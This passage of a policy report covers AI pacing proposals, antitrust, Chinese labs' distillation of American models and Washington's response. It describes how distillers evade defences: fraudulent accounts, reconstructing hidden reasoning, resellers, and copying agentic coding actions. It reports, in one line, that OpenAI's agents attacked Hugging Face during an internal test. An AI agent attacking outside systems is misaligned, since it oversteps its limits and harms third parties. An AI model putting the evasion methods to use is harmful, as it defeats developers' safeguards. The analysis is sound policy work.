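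Anthropic's revenue figures show little sign so far of lost customers. The company said in autumn 2025 that its annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. By May 2026 it was about $47 billion. Most of that growth came after DeepSeek's R1 became available for free. But rapid growth can hide lost customers, and these figures predate GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, Chinese models released in summer 2026 that can do much more of the coding work Anthropic sells. Cheap Chinese models are therefore a plausible threat to American labs' revenue, but the evidence doesn't show that they have reduced any lab's spending on safety.

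### Why the labs can't simply agree to slow down

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei used the same phrase for his plan in September and linked to the letter's website. Parekh reports that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. Alberto notes that Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI.

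Even if the main rivals all want to slow down, antitrust law is one obstacle to an agreement. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to improve products more slowly could look like one. Competitors have more freedom to adopt common safety standards than to agree on when each will train or sell its next model, but slowing down together would require them to agree on timing. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

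David Sacks attacked this part of the proposal the next day. He called OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly and said that if they really thought an unreleased model was dangerous, they could slow down by themselves. In his view, they wanted antitrust enforcement paused so they could form a cartel. His objection is stronger against short delays than long ones. A lab can take some precautions alone, as Anthropic has, but a lab that delayed a model for a year on its own would probably lose its place at the frontier, and rivals that cared less about safety could take over its customers and staff.

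Labs also have reasons not to trust each other. Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Musk and Altman, who founded OpenAI together, later faced each other in court. Even if the labs were on better terms, they couldn't see whether a rival had secretly started a training run or was using a new model to speed up its research. Huxiu compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which every lab would like to rest but none dares to stop first.

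Embedded evaluators could help verify labs' promises about pace. Amodei calls them the key step in doing so, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. An evaluator with access to a lab's records could confirm to rivals that a training run hadn't started, without revealing how the model worked. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

Better verification would also strengthen the commitments Anthropic has already made about competitors, because Anthropic expects that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to know whether those commitments apply. If OpenAI had excellent safeguards but kept the details secret, Anthropic would have no strong evidence of them and no duty to match them. By publishing proof of their precautions, labs can put pressure on each other to match them without a formal agreement.

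A law would solve the antitrust problem, since companies that obey the same legal limit don't have to make a pact. Amodei proposed one in November. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and would let government agencies or licensed testers block training and internal use as well as releases. Parekh reports that it would also set capability thresholds that no lab could pass until its safety and security had improved to match. A lab that obeyed could still lose time to Chinese rivals, though not to American ones.

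### Is China just a lobbying argument?

Companies have long cited China to get what they want from government. Altman did so in 2017 when he asked for billions of dollars, and so did the 2024 campaign against California's SB 1047. People still make the same argument against state laws. In its 2025 statement, Anthropic defended SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols, against claims that state regulation could slow the industry and "hand China the lead".

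Anthropic also invoked China in its answer, arguing that the real risk to American leadership came from selling advanced chips to China. This fits Amodei's stated beliefs, but it also suits the company, because export controls hold back the Chinese labs that make free alternatives to its products. Huang also appeals to American influence when he argues for selling the chips, and those sales would help his own business.

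Companies and political groups are spending heavily to influence AI rules. Leading the Future, a political group backed by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, campaigns against a patchwork of state AI laws. Innovation Council Action, which Sacks supports, planned to spend more than $100 million on the 2026 midterm elections. Anthropic gave $40 million to another group, Public First Action, and spent more on lobbying in Washington in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. We can tell from these figures, which Huxiu compiled, how much the companies care about the rules, but not whether they believe what they say about China.

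A better test is whether a company sticks to its view of China when doing so costs money. Anthropic refuses to sell its services to companies under Chinese control and says this costs it significant revenue, though it gives no figure. It claimed in 2025 to be the only frontier lab with such a restriction. OpenAI, by contrast, has stopped supporting export controls, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. OpenAI may have good reasons, but a company that saw China as the main danger would probably support the policy that does most to hold Chinese labs back.

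Amodei also weakened his own China argument in 2026, when he proposed a slowdown he had previously ruled out and then delayed his company's model. If China had only been an excuse for speed, he could have kept using it, so he probably does believe that China matters. The evidence of sincerity is weaker for executives who have given up less.

The labs' safety policies suggest that companies think about rivals differently when they write rules for themselves. In public debate the rival is usually China, but the clauses on when Anthropic must wait or OpenAI may relax its safeguards refer to any competitor. Lawyers might prefer general wording for many reasons, but it is hard to read these clauses as mainly about China.

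After signing a safety accord at the White House in September, Anthropic reportedly made a more general case for staying ahead, saying that "you can't do safety from second place". The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms thezvi lists, objected to the comment. Amodei has since taken a milder position. He argues that a leading company has more power to pull others towards good practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field and that a company in second place can still have some influence. If he is right, coming second to OpenAI or Google would reduce Anthropic's ability to improve safety but not end it.

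### Who would gain from a slowdown?

Critics of the slowdown accuse the labs of wanting to protect their position. Sacks calls it regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford large safety teams and constant audits, while a smaller company might run out of money before it reached the frontier. Huxiu similarly argues that Anthropic, which has invested heavily in safety, would gain if the government made its practices the industry standard. Others dismissed Amodei's September essay as marketing ahead of the share listing.

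Some of Anthropic's lobbying supports the suspicion. The company shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. According to Calvin, the bill would also have made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a company's systems. A company that wanted only to slow the industry down would have little reason to ask for that. In November, however, Amodei proposed making federal rules a minimum that states can exceed.

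Alberto thinks Amodei is mostly honest, partly because Amodei called for safety regulation long before he could influence it. Anthropic has also tried to spare small companies in its proposals. SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic says it supported this exemption and first suggested an early version of it. Even if Anthropic profits from safety rules, its warnings about dangerous models can still be correct.

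The critics also combine two opposing effects. Expensive audits and safety teams favour the companies that can already afford them. A limit on how fast the best models improve gives the companies behind time to catch up, which is why Huxiu thinks Musk would welcome one for xAI. Exempting small companies by law would reduce the first effect, but a growing company would still have to pay the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious competitor.

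## Would Chinese labs catch up if American labs slowed down?

If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have time to catch up only if they could maintain their own pace without American help. They currently get a lot of that help. ChinaTalk estimated on 3 December 2026 that Chinese labs are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American labs so closely. It concluded that the United States could slow down and keep more of its lead than people usually assume. The case for a safe slowdown depends on how far behind Chinese labs would be without American help, which researchers can only estimate, although they can measure the current gap.

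### What followers get from the leader

In distillation, the best-known form of drafting, a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers and, where possible, the reasoning. CNAS (2026), a security think tank in Washington, points out that the developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often.

Distillation saves chips because of how frontier labs now train. They have used up most of the text on the internet and rely increasingly on reinforcement learning, which is less efficient than imitation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A lab that distils gets the successful attempts without using chips to generate all the failed ones.

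Distillation is also an ordinary technique that American labs use to turn their own large models into cheaper ones. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes most distillation as harmless. It adds that a lab gains most from distillation in skills for which it has not yet built its own training methods.

Followers save money on data too. Frontier labs pay a premium for the newest datasets and practice environments, which sellers often offer to everyone else months later at a much lower price. Chinese researchers also read American papers and blog posts, and hear about promising techniques through gossip in San Francisco. Knowing that a method works saves them from running experiments that would have failed. Spies can also steal research secrets or a model's weights.

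A slowdown would affect these channels differently. If American labs stopped releasing better models, distillers would soon have nothing new to copy. Data that American labs had already bought would keep getting cheaper for a while, and spies could still steal unreleased models.

### From sixteen times the chips to six months

The best-known estimate of how much distillation helps Chinese labs catch up comes from IFP, and ChinaTalk describes the method. IFP starts with the lead of about 13 months that America's sixteenfold advantage in computing power should produce by itself. It then estimates that distillation cuts this lead by about half, to 6.5 months, which is close to the gap researchers measure.

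80,000 Hours says distillation helps Chinese labs as much as having four times as many chips would. That is equivalent to two doublings of computing power, at about 3.3 months per doubling.

IFP had little evidence for its figure of 6.5 months. It relied partly on experiments with DeepSeek's R1, in which a small model learned from 800,000 examples written by DeepSeek's strongest model. The small model's score on a maths test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. A weak student can learn a lot from a strong teacher, but the leading Chinese models are already strong. *DistillGuard* (2026), a test of defences against distillation, trained a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family on the answers of a larger Qwen model, and the small model's maths score fell from 68.4% to 67.8%. The two models had much the same pretraining, so the student may have had little left to learn. A Chinese lab that distils Claude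 probably falls between these two cases.

The result also depends on the ratio of American to Chinese computing power. Parrack's ninefold ratio gives an expected lead of about ten months, so drafting would explain less than four months of the gap between the expected and actual leads. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses a fivefold ratio, which lowers the expected lead to 7.5 months and the part explained by drafting to about one month. IFP's ratio is better suited to this purpose because it compares leading labs, while the other two compare whole countries. But if the true ratio were close to five, drafting would contribute little to Chinese labs' progress, and they would keep most of their speed if American labs slowed down.

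According to ChinaTalk, drafting is worth more than 6.5 months because distillation is only one of its channels. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap, which Hindustan Times puts at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. That is proportionally in line with IFP's estimate. However, Khan has also written for IFP, so the two estimates may not be independent.

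The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the gap has stayed at a few months since early 2025 because Chinese labs copy each American model and release their own version a few months later. Copying would keep the gap steady, but so would both groups of labs adding chips at similar rates. The AI Futures Project expects the gap to stay the same size largely because of what each side spends on chips and what the chips cost.

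### How much do Chinese labs copy?

Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges and concentrated on agentic coding. By September, Anthropic had reported that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages in five months, including 151 million that Alibaba collected in three months, mostly on software engineering and other long tasks.

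The White House has made similar accusations. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in July that Moonshot had built a platform for copying Anthropic's Fable model while evading detection (Fedasiuk 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*).

Anthropic and the White House both want to stop Chinese labs from distilling American models, so it helps that Reuters found evidence of the practice in Chinese sources. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. Reuters found that Chinese researchers and companies routinely use American models to write answers and code for training their own. But most of this work is meant to produce small, cheap models, and according to the report, distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model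 can do or remove the need for advanced chips.

Message counts don't measure how much a model improved. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before restricting models because of it.

American labs have recently made their models much harder to copy, which is something like an experiment on this question. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and use software to detect attempts to extract it. They have also moved to close a loophole, found in August, that let Chinese firms read the hidden reasoning. Anthropic now charges for suspicious requests even when Claude refuses them. It says its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99% and may cost it 5–7% of its revenue. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under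 1%.

A 99% cut may still leave a distiller with plenty of data. One per cent of 180 million messages is 1.8 million, more than twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its small model. Ten per cent would be 18 million, more than the total Anthropic reported in February. Anthropic expects that "attackers will find ways around these safeguards".

Hiding a model's reasoning can make distillation useless or even harmful to the student model. In *DistillGuard*, a student trained on answers alone scored 31.4% in maths, less than half its score before training. But ChinaTalk cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and students trained on the reconstructions improved dramatically. Chinese buyers can also use resellers, known as transfer stations, that offer access to Claude through foreign computers. Some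 sell their customers' conversations as training data.

Defences against copying are weakest in agentic coding. When Claude edits a file or runs a test on a customer's computer, the customer sees each action even if the reasoning is hidden. A Chinese lab can copy the actions, run tests to see which code works, and improve its model with its own reinforcement learning. American labs may therefore protect their models' mathematical ability while Chinese labs go on copying their coding ability, which matters more for automating AI research.

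If IFP is right about distillation, the gap should widen during 2027 unless distillers find a way around the new defences. Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is already having to deal with hidden reasoning. But Chinese labs are also losing access to rented chips, so a wider gap wouldn't prove that the defences had caused it.

### Could China manage without American models?

A developer at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, argues in the post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that copying matters less than people think. Distilled data mostly gives a model a good start, and the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. The developer suspects that Chinese labs copy because it is cheaper than paying experts to write training material, and says that China has plenty of experts if the labs need them.

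China's data industry isn't ready for that yet. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distil* describes a Chinese research team that tried local data suppliers and gave up because the quality was poor. The two accounts are compatible if Chinese labs could replace American models but would need time and money. In that case, an American slowdown would hurt them most in its first months, and one lasting several years would give them time to build what they had previously copied.

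Chinese labs have also made real discoveries. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says they lead the world in research on making models more efficient, and gives DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention as an example. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that distillation can improve a model only so much and doesn't fully explain Chinese progress.

An exceptionally efficient Chinese lab could in principle make up for a shortage of chips. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some developers need up to 61 times as much computing power as others to reach the same capability, which is more than the sixteenfold American advantage. But it also found that technical progress makes the most difference below the frontier, where it lets developers put existing abilities into smaller models. At the frontier, most of the improvement came from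 a nearly 5,000-fold increase in computing power. The study covers only models that don't reason step by step, so it may be a poor guide to current models.

ChinaTalk also doubts that being short of chips makes researchers more inventive. American labs can adopt any method that a Chinese lab publishes, and a lab with more chips can run more experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* calculated that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

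Chinese labs could narrow the difference by using domestic chips or renting more chips abroad. IFP's ratio already includes rented chips, which Chinese companies depend on heavily. ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, and in 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented servers. After Washington tightened the rules on renting this autumn, Zhipu reportedly postponed releases. Domestic chips are worse, so the AI Futures Project expects Chinese companies that have to rely on them to get less computing power for their money.

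### Slowing down by using fewer chips

ChinaTalk considers two versions of a slowdown. In one of them, American labs accept limits on their computing power or on using AI to do AI research. The AI Futures Project, Parrack and Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment have all set out how the United States might pace its labs, but ChinaTalk examines how Chinese labs would respond.

If a limit on computing power made American labs give up half of theirs, their advantage would fall from sixteenfold to eightfold. Losing that one doubling would shorten the lead that chips alone would give them by about 3.3 months. The lead they actually keep also depends on how much Chinese labs win back through distillation. The table below shows the lead if Chinese labs always win back 6.5 months, and if they always win back half of the lead that chips alone would give. The 3.3-month figure and the table are arithmetic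 based on IFP's calibration, not forecasts by IFP.

| Computing power American labs keep | Advantage | Lead if distillation stays worth 6.5 months | Lead if distillation recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 to 1 | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 to 1 | none | 3.3 months |

The last column is more realistic for large cuts, because a lab that has nearly caught up has little left to copy and can't overtake a model by imitating it. The AI Futures Project similarly assumed in its pacing proposal that Chinese labs would lose one day for every two that American labs lost. So ChinaTalk's conclusion that such a slowdown would use up part of the lead, but probably not all of it, looks reasonable if computing power is halved. The margin is thinner in agentic coding, where the same cut could reduce the American lead to less than a month if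 it is only four months now.

A ceiling on American computing power would be riskier than a single cut. Under a ceiling, Chinese labs would gain another 3.3 months each time they doubled their supply, so two doublings could erase a 6.5-month lead if distillation kept its full value. The timing would depend on how fast China could get chips.

It also matters who uses the chips that American labs give up. If a cloud company rented them to Chinese labs, China's computing power would grow as America's shrank. Halving American computing power and doubling China's would leave American labs with a fourfold advantage, as in the last row of the table.

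Milder safety measures would barely change the result of this calculation. The guess in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* is that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. If that means losing 2% of American computing power, it would set American labs back about three days. The estimate excludes proposals to pause AI progress entirely, but most safety advocates who propose this want China to pause too.

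### If AI does the research

A limit on AI-run research is harder to assess, because recursive self-improvement could change how much progress a lab makes in a month. Suppose that handing research over to AI doubles a lab's speed, and that Chinese labs become able to do this 6.5 months after American ones. If nobody holds back, American labs will make as much progress in those 6.5 months as they would have made in 13 months at the old speed, so their lead in ability will double even though their lead in time stays the same.

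Now suppose that American labs refuse to use AI in this way and continue at the old speed. They are still 6.5 months ahead when Chinese labs start using it. The Chinese labs then gain a month every month and catch up 13 months after the American labs first held back. If AI made research five times as fast, they would catch up after about eight months. On these assumptions, American labs could hold back for the first six months without losing any of their lead, but they could lose all of it soon afterwards. If their lead in coding were smaller, Chinese labs would catch up sooner.

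The example is too generous to Chinese labs in one respect. Automated researchers need chips to run on and for their experiments, so a lab with a sixteenth of the computing power would probably speed up less. Chinese labs would also have less to copy as they caught up.

AI-run research also may not speed up progress so much. In August, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) reported in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch's index showed no recent acceleration. They think full automation might only keep progress at its present rate, because chips run short or further improvements get harder to find. If so, a few months' lead would matter about as much as it does now.

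Fist and colleagues propose a narrower kind of pacing that would suit this uncertainty. The government would identify the kinds of AI-run research most likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. When a lab crossed one, it would have an incentive to move chips and staff from that research into safety work or into new uses for existing AI. Fist and colleagues stress that capabilities might still grow much faster than they do today. Chinese labs would then be trying to catch up with American labs that were still advancing. The American labs would also keep their chips and could return to faster research if China came too close.

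### Slowing down by releasing later

In ChinaTalk's other version, American labs keep building at full speed but test each model for longer before releasing it. The delay barely sets them back in the race, and Chinese labs have to wait longer for new models to copy.

Suppose American labs now hold their models for two months before release, and the best Chinese model is 6.5 months behind the best public American one. The true gap, counting unreleased American models, is then 8.5 months. If American labs wait six months longer to release their models and Chinese labs keep their old speed, the true gap stays at 8.5 months. If Chinese labs can only follow public American models at the same distance as before, it grows to 14.5 months. The real result should lie between these figures, which is why ChinaTalk expects longer delays to preserve the lead and possibly widen it.

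The lead would be much less visible, though. In the first case, the best public American model would be only two weeks ahead of the best Chinese one. People who follow public rankings would think China had caught up, and customers would have little reason to pay for the American model.

ChinaTalk suggests combining release delays with limits on computing power. On the same calibration, if longer delays cut the value of distillation by half, American labs would gain about 3.3 months, enough to offset halving their computing power.

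Theft could spoil this plan, because a spy who stole the weights of an unreleased model would give a Chinese lab everything the delay was meant to withhold. Each theft would also be worth more the longer American labs held their models back. The Chinese lab would still need chips to run the model and might not know how to build the next one, but it could train its own models on the stolen model's answers and full reasoning without being monitored.

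A more basic weakness is that delaying a release protects the public but does little about what the model does inside the lab. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so delaying the release of those models by another six months would not have prevented the attack. The slowdown that would best preserve the American lead therefore does the least to reduce the risk of losing control of AI during its development.

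### Are Chinese labs running the same race?

These calculations assume that Chinese labs would keep pushing towards the frontier if American labs slowed down, and some do want to. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, warned in 2024 that China "will forever be a follower" unless it moved from imitation to original work. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost reported that he thinks copying Claude can close the gap but is unlikely to let ByteDance surpass it, while The Information reported that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House.

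Even ambitious Chinese companies have taken much of their direction from American ones. According to *The Imitation Trap*, DeepSeek was considering nuclear fusion and air taxis before ChatGPT convinced Liang that language models and AGI were a good bet. Chinese equivalents still tend to appear four to six months after each American launch. A slowdown would leave these companies with fewer examples to follow, but it might push more of them towards the original research that Zhang and Liang want.

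Other Chinese executives have played down their chances. In January 2026, senior figures at Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu warned that China had only a slim chance of catching up because it lacked the resources, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026). One analyst suspected that they were trying to persuade Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's chips. Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. That gap may reflect export controls rather than a lack of ambition, since the controls limit what Chinese companies can buy and, by the AI Futures Project's estimate, raise the cost of their computing power by about 60%.

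The Chinese government seems to care a great deal about putting AI to use. The documents that Reuters reviewed show Beijing encouraging distillation because it makes AI cheap enough to spread through manufacturing. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* finds that Chinese AI companies also put adoption first, at home and abroad, and publish open-weight models partly for that reason. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) explains how this could become an advantage. Factories that use AI produce data nobody else has, Chinese companies use the data to improve their AI, and open models let them do this without the best chips. An American slowdown at the frontier would hardly affect that process.

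But adoption and frontier development aren't separate goals for a government that also wants AI for its military and police. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* describes Chinese work on distilled models for surveillance, public security and cyber operations, although the experiments used Western models from 2023 and 2024. Beijing has also begun to treat its best models as worth protecting. Xi Jinping backed open-source AI at the World AI Conference in July 2026, as the Trivium China Podcast discussed, but Chinese officials had been meeting since June to consider restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, which reports the meetings, says they had decided nothing. If American labs stalled, the Chinese government might decide to spend more on frontier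 models.

The safety practices of Chinese labs also matter, because in the race model the time American labs can spend on safety is their lead plus whatever time their rivals spend on precautions. ChinaTalk cites evidence that Chinese labs tend to rush out their models, which suggests that they spend little time on testing. Anthropic accuses them of releasing near-frontier models without guardrails against misuse. CAISI's tests support the accusation for at least one model, GLM-5.2, which refused none of the ten hacking tasks. We can't tell from this whether Chinese labs check their own agents for attempts to escape or deceive. Those checks would matter more if the labs began to automate their research. Without them, a Chinese lab that caught up during an American slowdown would run the same risks that American labs had slowed down to avoid.

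## Would Washington accept a slowdown?

An American lab can slow down without the government's permission. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, and Anthropic put off a training run. Labs need Washington when they want their American rivals to slow down too, because a federal law could make every lab wait and would protect them from antitrust suits. The White House has rejected the idea of slowing down but has accepted, and once imposed, some measures that a slowdown might include.

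### What Trump has said and signed

In the introduction to the 2025 AI Action Plan, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, three of President Trump's senior advisers, wrote that the race "is America's to win". They didn't say how far ahead the country must be before it can slow down without risking defeat.

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, Trump wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needs is "a strong and smart (High IQ!) President". The National reports that he also said whoever won the race with China would control the world economy, and that "a sick conspiracy" was working against AI and data centres, to China's delight. In the same post he claimed that his administration had already stopped people in AI from doing bad things. So he rejected standing rules but didn't rule out stepping in himself. Later that month he said the United States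 was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News and the Associated Press.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes describe it as a promise by the companies to police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Amodei says the accord calls for steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and can't be enforced in court, NDTV Profit reported. On 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

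Press accounts of the accord mention no limit on how fast models may improve, no waiting period and no government power to stop a model. Yet leaders from four of the six companies had backed a slowdown two weeks earlier. Either they didn't press for a limit on speed, or the White House, Meta or Nvidia didn't want one.

On 30 November Amodei proposed a law to slow AI development. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which the industry would raise only as safeguards were shown to work. Parekh points out that their essay names no enforcer and describes no role for government. The White House doesn't seem to have answered either essay publicly. But on 3 December Trump signed a law that speeds up permits for energy projects and other infrastructure. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and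 Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the White House expects the law to let companies build more data centres, and that Trump presented it as a way to compete with China. Congress had written the bill before the essays appeared, so it wasn't a reply to them, but it shows which way federal policy was moving.

### The order that took Anthropic's models off the market

The administration had already held back two of the world's strongest models that summer. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and only selected cyber defenders, infrastructure providers and biology researchers could use it.

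Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all its customers. The article calls the order the first known use of American export control law against a particular frontier model.

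Chow (2026) wrote in the South China Morning Post that officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. Anthropic said that the government had described only one narrow method, and only verbally. When the company reviewed a demonstration, it found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals* quotes the company as saying that applying the government's standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

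By 1 July the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and Anthropic had restored access. The department never explained the controls, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026). The models had been unavailable for almost three weeks, longer than either of OpenAI's training pauses.

*US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) called the order a reversal of American policy. The order shows that an administration opposed to AI regulation will withdraw a commercial product when it sees a security threat, even at a high cost to an American company. But Washington was trying to control who could use the models, which is the purpose of export controls. Anthropic could keep developing its next model, although its foreign staff could not use the newest ones. In this report's terms, the order worked like a release delay, so it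 is weak evidence of whether officials would accept pacing.

Security may not have been the only motive, either. Zafar notes that the restrictions came after the Pentagon had flagged Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and the order did not apply to any other lab.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's proposed law has five parts, and Washington already does something similar to the first three. Labs would have to assess the risks of every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check models for biological, cyber and national security risks and for loss of control. Every lab would have to host embedded evaluators. Anthropic already let American agencies test Fable 5 in the weeks before its release, and the accord asks for outside auditors.

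The remaining two parts concern speed. One is the wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab can use a new frontier model to improve the next. The other would stop labs from building models above a set capability threshold until their safety and security had caught up. In September Amodei had also suggested limiting the computing power labs use for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds, because a lab can get past one by making its models safer, whereas a limit on computing power slows every lab, however careful.

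Parekh thinks the power to block a training run is the most far-reaching idea in the essay. Combined with the thresholds, it would come close to requiring a licence to train, since an agency could stop a model without showing imminent harm. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process so that officials can't make what he calls arbitrary, secretive decisions. His request is understandable after what happened to Anthropic in June.

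Amodei wants product liability to apply alongside regulation, so people harmed by a model could sue its developer even if the developer had obeyed the law.

### What Congress was doing before the election

By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The Republican leadership was in no hurry to pass one. When the executives came to the White House to sign the accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*).

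Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the most relevant bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it deals with risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. These provisions are close to Amodei's first three principles, but the bill doesn't include the power to block training.

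Trahan has been rewriting the bill since the election. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that her new version would require labs to disclose and audit their use of recursive self-improvement. This is the closest proposal in Congress to Amodei's waiting period, though labs could comply without waiting. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

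After Amodei, Altman and Musk came out for slowing down, Senator Bernie Sanders said he wanted to go much further. When you are racing towards a cliff, he said, you don't just ease off the accelerator, "you hit the brakes". Other members of Congress accept more of the argument about competition. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House has more than two dozen members and two Democratic co-chairs, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, alongside a Republican, Nathaniel Moran. They want to curb the dangers of AI without giving up American leadership in the field.

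### Did voters ask for a slowdown?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterms on 3 November (Associated Press, *Democrats win the US House and Senate*; for the Senate, PBS News, *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races*, 2026). By 1 December they had 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to Lau and colleagues.

AI mattered in the election, but it is hard to tell how much. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Yet the Associated Press named high prices, the war with Iran and corruption as voters' main frustrations. The NBC result also combines AI with data centres, and someone who objects to a data centre because it will raise her electricity bill may have no opinion about how quickly Anthropic should train its next model. Parekh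 reports that candidates for governor who promised tougher rules on data centres won from Texas to Georgia, but this is better evidence of anger about data centres than of support for a slowdown.

Democratic leaders haven't decided how to handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a special AI committee, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one to keep their own authority. Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate, beat a challenger who had backed a joint committee, and hasn't said whether he wants one. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill.

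### What a veto leaves possible

Any bill needs Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and on election night he vowed to veto Democratic bills. An override takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member votes, Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Most bills also need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans before a bill reached Trump. A pacing law that he opposed would almost certainly fail.

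Trump left some room for a bargain. "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us," he told The New York Times, but he added that he was open to good ideas, according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026). The permitting law, whose sponsors included two Democratic senators, is an example of such a bargain. It gave Trump faster construction, and it gave Democrats an answer to complaints about electricity bills by requiring new data centres to plan how they will pay for any extra electricity demand or build their own power supply.

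A similar deal on safety might trade federal requirements for limits on state laws, which the White House wants and can't get without Congress. Trahan's rewrite makes that deal harder to reach because it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so Trump would get little of what he wants in return for his signature. The same change makes the bill more attractive to people who want strong safety rules.

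Congress can also attach measures to bills that a president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill, and members of both parties are already trying this with chip controls. Committees can demand documents and testimony without the president's signature, and Democrats and outside groups have signalled that they want to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. An investigation can't force a lab to slow down, but it could make hurrying after an accident embarrassing.

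### The fight over state laws

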